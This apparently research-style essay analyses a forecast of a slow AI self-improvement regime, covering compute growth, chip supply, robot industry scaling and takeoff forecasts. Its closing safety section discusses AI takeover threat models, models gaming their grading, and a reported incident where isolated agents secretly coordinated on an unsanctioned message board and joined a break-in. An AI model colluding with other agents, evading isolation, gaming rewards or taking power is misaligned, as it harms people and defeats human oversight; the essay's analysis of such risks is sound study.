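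Thorstad's most convincing argument is his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a small increase in the ability to design intelligent systems leads to a large improvement in those systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing helped to create the computer, when an average person would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. The same reply, which Ord's mathematics supports, applies to the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic. It also applies to the claim that a year without an intelligence explosion is evidence that none will come.

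### Values that keep the regime slow

To see how long a slow regime could last, suppose that AI must improve its software a thousandfold before it can discover strong continual learning. The figure is invented, since nobody knows how far away the discovery is. Compute stays fixed and every cycle takes three months. Each cycle adds g × A^r to the software level A, which starts at 1, so g is the gain in the first cycle. If g is 32%, the first cycle's pace would roughly triple software efficiency in a year.

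| r | First gain 10% | First gain 32% | First gain 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 154 years | 48 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 18 years | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 6 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

With r = 1, the regime can last about 20 years, as in Nesov's timeline, only if each cycle gains around 10%. If the first cycle gains 32%, r has to be about 0.7 or lower for the regime to last that long. With no duplicated effort, this corresponds to a return to research of at most about 0.76, which is inside the ranges that Eth and Davidson and Tadepalli give, but below the middle of both. At r = 1.5, the regime ends within six years in every case, even though no cycle gets shorter than three months.

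The shorter the cycle, the smaller the gain per cycle must be for progress to stay slow. With r = 1, efficiency triples in a year if each three-month cycle gains 32%, each one-month cycle 10% or each one-week cycle 2%. Automating the loop would therefore speed up progress if the AI achieved more between one model and the next, or if the old delays had been holding research back, but not if it only divided the same year of research into shorter cycles.

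The strongest argument for a long slow regime is that progress depends on full-scale experiments. If labour can't replace them, fixed compute caps useful research effort, and r eventually falls to 1 − β, as it would if the number of researchers stopped growing. More chips would raise both that cap and k, so these durations are too long if compute keeps growing.

The equations also make A grow smoothly, so they leave out the sudden change that Nesov's argument depends on. A single idea could lead to strong continual learning and cut the generation time from months to a day. A gain of only 1% a day would then multiply A by 38 in a year.

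## Compute growth: the expected slowdown and the industrial route to faster cycles

Until somebody has such an idea, the surest way to speed up the loop is to give it more compute. With ten times as many chips, an automated company could run more experiments, train a bigger model or finish the same training sooner. Nesov estimates that a thousandfold increase in compute would let the slow loop find the missing architecture by brute force. He expects the ordinary chip industry to fall far short of that, so his timeline depends on robots building a much larger chip industry.

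### Model sizes up to 2031

The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts (GW). Nesov starts from the power that a leading company could devote to one pretraining run, then works out how much arithmetic the chips could do in three months at 40% of their theoretical speed. For 2031 he assumes about 11 GW of Feynman, a chip generation that Nvidia plans for 2028. He guesses that a gigawatt would run 450,000 processors, each performing 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second:

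11 × 450,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2031 | 10–11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

Total parameters grow faster than active parameters because newer systems have far more memory. Nesov expects models from 2028 onward to have 30 total parameters for every active one, compared with about eight in 2026. A shortage of data makes the models larger still. The 2031 run would ideally train 12 trillion active parameters on 3,000 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion distinct tokens exist, a fifteenth as many. He splits the shortfall evenly between model size and repeated data, so the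 model has about four times as many active parameters and trains on the data about four times.

Each number is a guess that depends on several others, but the total isn't unusual. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030 and would need about 6 GW of power.

A thousand times as much compute on the same chips would take 10,000 gigawatts, more than eight times the capacity of all the power stations in the United States. At the current cost of about $50 billion a gigawatt, the data centres would cost $500 trillion, over four times what the world economy produces in a year.

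This calculation assumes that the loop always needs the largest models, because Nesov thinks even today's best models probably fall just short of being able to learn the skills for automating model-building. Smaller models may eventually be enough. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that GPT-5.4 has fewer active parameters than GPT-4 and costs less to run, though it is far better. If the first model that can run the loop has equally good but smaller successors, each cycle will need less compute, and new chips will have to supply only part of the factor of 1,000.

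### The case for a slowdown

Nesov first argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow, mainly because spending would level off. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the speed of the largest training system was on course to grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Chips that do more for the same price contributed only a factor of 1.4 a year, and higher spending contributed the rest. A training system cost about $25 billion in 2026, and at the same pace its successors would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Once spending levels off, growth would fall to 1.4 times a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take until about 2050. A commenter expected chip output to grow 1.3 times a year and chip performance to improve 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of about 1.55 times a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045.

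Money has since turned out to be less of a limit. In March 2026 Dylan Patel and his interviewer put that year's capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple OpenAI's 2025 figure according to Epoch AI. The 11 GW for Nesov's 2031 model would cost $550 billion, which is no longer an absurd sum for a very large company to spend over several years. His 2026 version of the argument relies more on how many chips the world can make.

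Transistors barely shrink any more, so each new generation of chips adds less. On Nesov's figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips performs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and a gigawatt of the newer Rubin chips about 5.1 × 10²¹. Part of that large gain comes from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, which Nvidia can't keep doing. The guess for Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is about 6.3 × 10²¹ per gigawatt, only about a quarter more than Rubin.

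More computing then requires more chips, and the machines that print them are scarce. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light to draw the finest patterns on silicon wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel calculates how many of these machines it takes to produce a gigawatt of Rubin chips in a year:

- 55,000 of the most advanced wafers × 20 EUV exposures each = 1.1 million exposures
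- memory and other wafers bring the total to about 2 million
- 75 exposures an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% working time ≈ 590,000 a year for each machine
- 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5

The world had 250 to 300 of these machines in early 2026. ASML was making about 70 a year, and he expected that to rise to a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, for a total of around 700 machines. If all of them worked on AI chips, they could produce 200 GW a year. After that, adding 100 machines a year would raise that output by only about 14%, not counting improvements to the machines.

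ASML can't build more machines at will, because each one needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, and the supply chain includes over ten thousand firms. Chipmakers have also used up an easier source of growth, which was to move capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Nvidia is already the largest customer of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips.

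Chip retirements also slow growth. If factories add 100 GW a year and chips last five years, the stock stops growing at 500 GW. Nesov expects retirements to start catching up with production around 2032. However, chips may stay in use longer than five years. Dylan Patel reports that some AI companies have signed new two- and three-year contracts for two-year-old H100 chips at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost their owners about $1.40 an hour. If chips lasted ten years, the same production would support 1,000 GW.

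### Objections and newer forecasts

Several of Nesov's readers doubted the slowdown. They pointed out that Nvidia has planned new generations for years ahead, that TSMC is unlikely to run short of factory space twice, and that Google designs its own chips. Factory space is a temporary limit, because a chip factory takes two to three years to build. But Google's chips compete for the same TSMC capacity, so they add less to the total supply than a separate source of chips would. Dylan Patel says that when Google asked for more capacity in 2026, TSMC could offer only another 5 to 10%.

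Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that companies could also go back to older factories that don't need EUV, since at the same numerical precision Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip is still about a third as fast as its Blackwell-generation successor. Dylan Patel agreed that this might happen if compute became valuable enough, but thought it unlikely because the comparison makes the old process look better than it is. Nvidia's Rubin chip is already about 16 times as fast as the A100.

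Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published with a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's current share of the actual computing is nearer 5%. China may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade, but they would matter more for the 2030s.

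ASML's plans are better evidence against a fixed ceiling. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. The company is looking for ways to expand further and began building a second large campus in September. According to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*, analysts at JPMorgan think ASML is considering making more than 110 EUV machines in 2028, about two years ahead of Dylan Patel's schedule. The effect by 2030 would still be modest. If ASML made 110, 130 and 150 machines in 2028, 2029 and 2030, the world would have about 815 EUV machines instead of roughly 700.

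Europe 2031 forecasts a slowdown much like Nesov's. It expects growth in the world's AI compute to fall from a past rate of 3.4 times a year to about 2.2 times in 2026 and 1.25 times by 2031, with capacity rising from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW. The forecast is only partly independent support for Nesov's, because it checks its total against Dylan Patel's figure of 700 machines. The leading companies are slowing down less so far. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year since 2025, compared with 3 times a year before.

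| Growth in compute per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 3.55 times (training systems, 2022–2026) | 5.5 years |
| 2.2 times (world capacity, 2026) | 9 years |
| 1.55 times (commenter's estimate) | 16 years |
| 1.4 times (Nesov, with flat spending) | 21 years |
| 1.25 times (world capacity, 2031) | 31 years |

If compute grows 1.55 times a year, it would reach a thousand times its 2031 level around 2047, within Nesov's window, even without robots. But if adding chips accounts for a factor of 1.3 a year, power demand would rise over those 16 years from 370 GW to more than 24,000 GW, around seven times as much electricity as the world generates today. It is hard to see how an industry could get that big without something like the robots in Nesov's timeline.

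A slowdown in chips would also take time to affect AI progress. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. On that view, a sharp slowdown by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

### The industrial route

Nesov's way out of the shortage has four stages, which he offers as an upper bound and not as a forecast:

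| Stage | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over model-building | – | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Industry converts to making robots | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Robot industry doubles ten times | about 10 years | 2044–2050 |

The lengths don't add up exactly to the dates, but the differences are small. Adding the shortest lengths to 2028 gives 2043, and adding the longest to 2032 gives 2050.

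Nesov bases the conversion stage on the chip industry, which he thinks needed five or six years to reorganise around AI after ChatGPT. By the end of this stage, the robot industry is about the size of today's car industry, which takes in two to three trillion dollars a year. People do most of the building until then, after which the robots supply their own labour and a shortage of workers no longer stops the industry from growing. Ten doublings multiply its capacity by 1,024. Nesov expects model-building to be about ten times as fast by 2038–2043 and a hundred times as fast by 2042–2047, so the decisive invention would probably come before the last doubling.

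The incentive to build the robots would be enormous. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour, and so pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. One of Nesov's readers expects investors to start mass production even before robots are profitable, as they did with data centres, which would bring the timeline forward by a few years. Another reader replied that most humanoid robots are sold in China, where about three-quarters of the demand comes from education and research. Many technologies have attracted a surge of investment and then found only a small market.

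### Could industry double every year?

Binder tests the doubling time with the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast an economy without human workers could copy itself if it reinvested everything and used no new technology. Its output would double about once a year, even if robots and chips cost considerably more than expected. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would lack workers. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double, at today's costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

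A simple equation shows what construction delays do to these figures. Suppose that an industry would grow at a rate a if new factories worked immediately, but each one starts producing T years after the investment. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT)

For a yearly doubling, a is 0.69. With a one-year delay, g falls to 0.44 and a doubling takes 1.6 years, consistent with Binder's finding that the economy still doubles in well under two years. If everything took 2.5 years to build, as a chip factory does, a doubling would take 2.2 years and ten doublings would take 22 years. But chip factories are only a small part of the economy, so their long construction time would probably make compute lag a few years behind the rest of industry without slowing all of industry.

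Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI directing human workers, machines that copy themselves, and manufacturing with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for much faster growth, with doubling times of a week, at which Nesov's last ten years would take ten weeks. Growth that fast presumably needs technology far beyond today's. An AI that learns slowly would have to invent this technology through the same loop that the scenario assumes is too slow, so weekly doublings are a poor guide to Nesov's scenario. The first phase fits it better, because people following an AI's instructions could start the conversion before the robots are good enough.

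Production of a single product has often doubled within a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, though only about 16,000 were made in 2025. Production of robot arms, an established industry that makes 570,000 a year, doubles only about every eight years. During the Second World War, the annual growth factor of American fighter production rose from 1.25 to 2.8. They calculate that with a comparable shock today, output of established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months.

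These cases show that a single industry can double every year, but it can take workers, materials and buildings from other industries. American car factories, for example, switched to making military vehicles during the war. A whole economy has no other industries to draw on, and none has ever doubled every year for ten years. The evidence for that stage is therefore Binder's calculation, not the historical record.

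The conversion stage may also take longer than the three to five years Nesov allows. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that turn a motor's speed into strength at a joint, and the world now makes enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Matching the roughly 90 million cars made each year would take another three or four doublings. If each doubling took 10 to 16 months, the whole conversion would last about six to nine years, which could push the end of the timeline a few years past 2050. But this estimate leaves out any help from advanced AI or from the robots themselves.

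Work that robots can't do also limits growth. Binder reasons that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone else is free to move to that task. He expects somebody to have automated the remaining tasks by then. A thousandfold expansion, though, requires the share left to people to fall to about one in a thousand. Making the optics for EUV machines could be among the last jobs to be automated, since Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. Slow-learning AI would have to learn such a craft one model at a time.

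Raw materials seem a smaller problem. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even much higher mining costs would hardly affect growth. Energy is a more serious concern. If the 370 GW of 2031 grew a thousandfold with no gain in efficiency, AI alone would use about 20 times as much energy as humanity uses now. Sunlight could supply that much, but more efficient chips would make the last few doublings much easier.

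### Why a thousand times the compute may not mean a thousand times the speed

Nesov assumes that with a thousand times the compute, each model-building cycle takes a thousandth of the time, so three months of training would take about two hours. But each batch of text has to wait for the weight update from the previous batch, and within a batch each layer has to wait for the one before it. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that these two kinds of waiting limit how fast training can run, however many chips are used.

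Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the calculation. A run with D tokens, in batches of B tokens, takes D/B steps. In each step the data passes forwards and backwards through n layers. The chips have to exchange results twice per layer in each direction, and each exchange takes at least a time t, the latency. The shortest possible run therefore lasts

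(D/B) × 4 × n × t

With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, one step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Nesov's 2031 model is trained on 200 trillion tokens repeated 3.9 times, or 780 trillion tokens in total (D). With batches of 4 million tokens, the size OpenAI used for GPT-3, training takes 195 million steps, or almost ten days. Even with unlimited chips, the run would be only about nine times shorter.

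The largest possible run also shrinks quickly as training time gets shorter. On the same assumptions, with 20 training tokens per parameter, it is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for three months of training. Halving the time halves both the maximum number of parameters and the maximum amount of data, so it cuts the maximum compute to a quarter. In two hours, the largest possible run would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

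Chips become inefficient well before they reach this limit, because they spend more of their time waiting for data. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate, this inefficiency starts to matter in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a level that Nesov's 2028 model already exceeds. The fastest specialised connections between chips raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Further hardware improvements might raise it by another factor of 100 at most, and latency has improved more slowly than any other important chip feature.

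Larger batches are the most promising way around the limit, because they mean fewer steps. Beyond a critical size, however, adding text to a batch improves each step very little. Researchers at Harvard measured how this size changes in the work behind the Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, and Epoch AI quotes their formula:

B = 17.75 × D^0.47

For 780 trillion tokens, this formula gives batches of nearly 180 million tokens. The shortest possible run then takes a little over five hours, about 1/400 of three months. That would be much of the speedup Nesov needs, but the formula comes from far smaller training runs and may not hold at this scale. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time.

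The range from nine to 400 comes largely from one poorly understood quantity. Automated researchers would have more than a decade to work on it, and progress would be easy to measure, so the pessimistic end of the range looks unlikely to still hold by the 2040s.

RLVR may be harder to shorten. An agent needs 14 hours for one attempt at a day-long task, far more than two hours, and extra chips hardly speed up a single attempt. Nesov sizes his future models so that reading them from memory limits generation to about 80 tokens per second. A cycle with many rounds of training on day-long tasks would therefore still take weeks, unless hardware for generating tokens improves a great deal.

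### Whether parallel runs would do instead

Even when extra compute can't shorten a training run, a company can use it to do more runs at the same time. Today a company can test only a few designs at full size, which may be one of the main limits on research. With a thousand times the compute, it could test a thousand times as many designs in one cycle.

How much this helps depends on the kind of discovery needed. Suppose a full-scale run takes three months, and one run in 4,000 happens to try the right architecture. A company that does four runs a year would need about 1,000 years on average to find it, while one that does a thousand runs at once would need about a year. But if the discovery takes 40 steps, and each step requires a model trained on the result of the last, the search takes ten years however many runs the company does in parallel. Cutting each run to ten days would shorten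 that to a little over a year.

Nesov expects a slow regime because the important steps have to happen one after another, so he can't rely too heavily on parallel runs. Suppose the slow loop would need 200 years to find the architecture at its original speed. With cycles a thousand times shorter, the search would take about ten weeks. If they were only nine times shorter, it would take 22 years and run well past 2050 unless much of it could be done in parallel.

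## How the slow regime could end, and what it would mean for safety

The route through robots and chip factories may take until after 2050, so how long the slow regime lasts probably depends on whether something faster ends it first. People could find strong continual learning, or the weak form could improve into it. Larger models could make an easy discovery that people missed. The present loop could also prove fast enough to end the slow regime early by itself.

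### Waiting for a human discovery

Ending the slow regime this way would take one good idea and a company willing to try it. Many people are looking for that idea because, as Transformer reports, many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest.

Scott Alexander estimates the wait in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is answering people who think that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than another t years is

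T / (T + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

The same formula gives Nesov some support. It implies a 27% chance that no advance as big as the transformer arrives by 2050, and a 40% chance that none as big as deep learning does. Alexander thinks the formula overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AIs will increasingly help them.

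Nesov replies that strong continual learning is already a very old problem, so another 15 years without a solution wouldn't be very unlikely. He says the transformer in some sense took more than 60 years to invent. One reader objected that a transformer would have been useless for most of that time, because even a minimal one has tens of millions of parameters. If designs tend to appear soon after computers can run them, the 60 years are little evidence of how hard such ideas are to find. Nesov thinks present computers could already run a strong continual learner. If he is right, hardware isn't holding the discovery back, and the fact that no one has made it yet is mild evidence that the idea is hard to find.

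Alexander also expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. He thinks that if scaling stalled, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals. That seems optimistic about the proposals. His view also suggests that the slow regime could last if models improved a little less each year, because companies would never get a clear signal to look elsewhere.

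### Improvement by degrees

Customers already want models that remember, so companies will keep working on weak continual learning whatever happens to scaling. Nesov allows that this apparently harmless technology might lead step by step to the strong form. No single insight would be necessary, and each step would pay for itself. New technologies also usually work badly at first and improve later.

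The main argument against this route out of the slow regime is that extending a prompt doesn't lead naturally to rewriting weights. A company could make memory cheaper and more accurate for a decade without teaching a model one deep skill. Self-distillation experiments are more promising because they change the weights, though so far they mostly preserve what the model could already learn from its prompt.

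Gradual progress could still have a sudden effect. Suppose each lasting update has a 10% chance of ruining the model. The model would then last about 10 updates on average. At a 1% risk it would last about 100, and at 0.1% about 1,000. Models with 1% and 0.1% risks would look almost the same in a test of single updates, but only the 0.1% model could build hundreds of new skills on top of each other.

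### What larger models might notice

Nesov estimates that the compute used for the largest training run will grow about 170-fold between 2026 and 2031. He thinks this growth might produce abilities that nobody can identify at a smaller scale, and that the resulting models might make discoveries that don't require a new body of deep technique. This is partly why he gives even odds of takeoff by 2032.

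The mathematical results of 2026 make this exit more plausible, because they showed that a model that knew the existing literature could solve many open problems. A model could find a better learning rule in the same way if the rule is short and works in a small experiment. But each new generation of models will search the same ideas, so the easy discoveries should run out. This exit also becomes less likely after 2032, when compute grows more slowly.

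Nesov isn't sure that the models of the early 2030s will be much smarter than today's. He expects them to have the general awareness of a very smart person. The models of 2028–2029 should show how much scale still adds, because by then training compute will have covered about half of the 170-fold increase on a logarithmic scale.

### The loop as its own exit

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a simple way to date the automation of coding. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the present factor at 2, the doubling time at five months and the factor at full automation at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

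log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of about May 2028. Extrapolations from company revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's study of Anthropic. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

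Lifland and colleagues also expect the intelligence explosion in 2027, but according to Nesov, a company that reaches their milestone has only entered the slow regime.

The group's work supports Nesov a little. The group recently added to its model the time needed to retrain an AI with newly discovered methods, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead suspects that the model omits other such delays, so he makes a quarter of his simulated takeoffs last at least six months. These adjustments are far too small to produce a twenty-year regime, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a fixed delay does not prevent very fast progress.

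The loop also needs good ideas. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two other participants thought AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

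### Why a late discovery would spread fast

ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up. A new paradigm found in 2030 wouldn't require the same wait, because any leading company would have enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain with it.

A rough estimate shows how much hardware would be waiting. If the world has 370 GW of AI computing in 2031, all as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin chips, it can perform about

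370 × 5.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second

That is enough to run 19 billion minds at human speed if a human-level mind needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Byrnes guesses, or 19 million if it needs 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range. The hardware of early 2026 could have supported at most about a thirtieth as many. A single company would control only part of the total and would have to take chips from paying customers, but it could reassign them far faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

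The delay between discovery and takeoff also depends on how much research remains after the first success. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like design would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from its first impressive result to superintelligence. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Ten thousand AI agents, each doing one person's work at human speed, would finish 30 person-years in about a day, not counting time for experiments.

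Critics of Byrnes expect a slower transition. They think the first version of a new design would probably work poorly, and that large companies would probably be the first to make it work well, at great expense. Developers could also combine the new design with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

### What the forecasts measure

Takeoff could come many years after AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander treats the two separately and gives self-improvement as the reason to expect a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. The gap could be long if compute shortages or the limits of the paradigm take effect only after AGI arrives. Nesov's slow regime is a detailed version of that possibility.

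In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make today's training on prepared tasks pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't near. Nesov's scenario is a third possibility, an AGI that still depends on prepared tasks and learns slowly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Byrnes, estimated the odds of a sudden change in method. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He put the chance of a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at 20% at any time before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

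Greenblatt also thought it 65% likely that language models would be the main route to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035, but only about 30% likely that companies would reach superintelligence basically by scaling them. He stressed that he hadn't thought these figures through. Even so, they allow for a substantial chance that a new method will appear after AGI, as Nesov expects.

Other forecasts are about automating research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explicitly excludes takeoff. It also criticises an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, in which one uncertain parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, so the forecasts for 2027 are a large change in seven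 months.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. In a takeover, AIs gain control over people, which they might do without first becoming superintelligent.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date | On Nesov's account |
|---|---|---|---|
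| Nesov | Takeoff | 50% by 2032 | End of the slow regime |
| Alexander | Advance as large as the transformer | 25% within 3 years | Possible end |
| Greenblatt | Sudden jump before AI can automate AI research | 10% | The regime may never start |
| Greenblatt | Sudden jump before vastly superhuman AI | 20% | Possible end |
| METR | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 | Start of the slow regime |
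| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Start of the slow regime |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within 3 years | Possible in either regime |

Forecasts of superintelligence also vary. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They could be right about society even if a takeoff happens inside one company, though a superintelligence might not need those organisations to change.

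In interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025, researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 participants dismissed recursive improvement outright, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The sample isn't representative, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some joined on the recommendation of others. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

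### Ruthenis on sleepwalking models

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, compares language models to sleepwalkers. In this account they match a problem to similar ones from training without really looking at it, which is why a strong model can still fail a simple trick question. Ruthenis describes four possible futures:

- Current models already have general intelligence, and steady progress leads to superintelligence (5%).
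- They will acquire it suddenly at some later scale (10%).
- They never acquire it but still automate research within their own paradigm, with dramatic results (5%).
- They never acquire it and can't automate that research, or they automate it with disappointing results (80%).

The third future, which Ruthenis calls the "sleepwalking Singularity", is closest to Nesov's slow regime. In both, language models improve language models without finding a fundamentally better way to learn. But Ruthenis expects this loop to quickly reach the limit of the paradigm and stop there. The resulting system might do a thousand years of familiar work in hours and still be unable to have a new idea. In Nesov's regime, by contrast, AIs can learn almost anything with enough model-building cycles, so they eventually find the new architecture themselves.

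Ruthenis also thought that models could automate formal mathematics without general intelligence, by drawing on an enormous stock of known results. The Riemann proof fits that prediction well. The 80% probability given to a weak or failed loop looks too high after METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress. However, people still direct most of the work there.

Ruthenis guesses that discovering a better paradigm could take anywhere from no time at all to ten years. A long wait for such a breakthrough doesn't seem to make it any more or less likely in the next year. If the chance of takeoff is 50% over the six years to 2032 and the yearly chance is constant, the yearly chance is about 11%. The chance of no takeoff by 2050 would then be only 6%, compared with 27% under Lindy's Law. Nesov's figure should be above 6%, because he expects the yearly chance to fall once compute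 growth slows.

### Whether the slow regime is safer

Nesov thinks it somewhat plausible that language models without continual learning could be kept fairly well aligned (acting as people intend) even while they build an enormous robot economy. One reason to agree is that their weights stay fixed between releases, so testers can examine the same model that customers will use, and a company can withdraw a bad one. A model that rewrites its weights every day could come to behave differently from the version that testers examined.

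He is more worried about the transition to the fast regime. In his bad case, human researchers find the new architecture while language models can help only with details, and they give it all the computing power built for language models without understanding what they are doing. If the discovery comes later, far more numerous and competent AIs could manage the transition themselves, and might preserve their own degree of alignment through it. In that case, a long slow regime would be useful preparation.

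This argument requires AIs that are already trustworthy, since a misaligned AI would also have an incentive to design its successor. Ruthenis compares the plan, in which each generation aligns the next, to a game of telephone, where small errors are passed on. Twenty years of two-month cycles would mean 120 handovers. If each had a 1% chance of introducing an error that nobody repaired, the chance of alignment surviving all of them would be only about 30%. But slow cycles give people time to find and repair errors, which is the best argument for them.

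Nesov says that AIs of the slow regime would be in an excellent position to take over well before the robot economy reaches its full size. They might do it gradually and mostly peacefully, as people hand over one decision after another, and still leave humanity permanently without power or extinct. Robots would make this easier by removing a protection that is sometimes cited, which is that AIs need people to run the power grid and the chip factories.

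Christiano's worry also applies to current methods, because he thinks training rewards models for high scores more than for real help and teaches them to game the grading. Fixed weights make a model easier to test, but they don't stop its copies from coordinating, and agents have already done serious harm together without strong continual learning. METR's August 2026 investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

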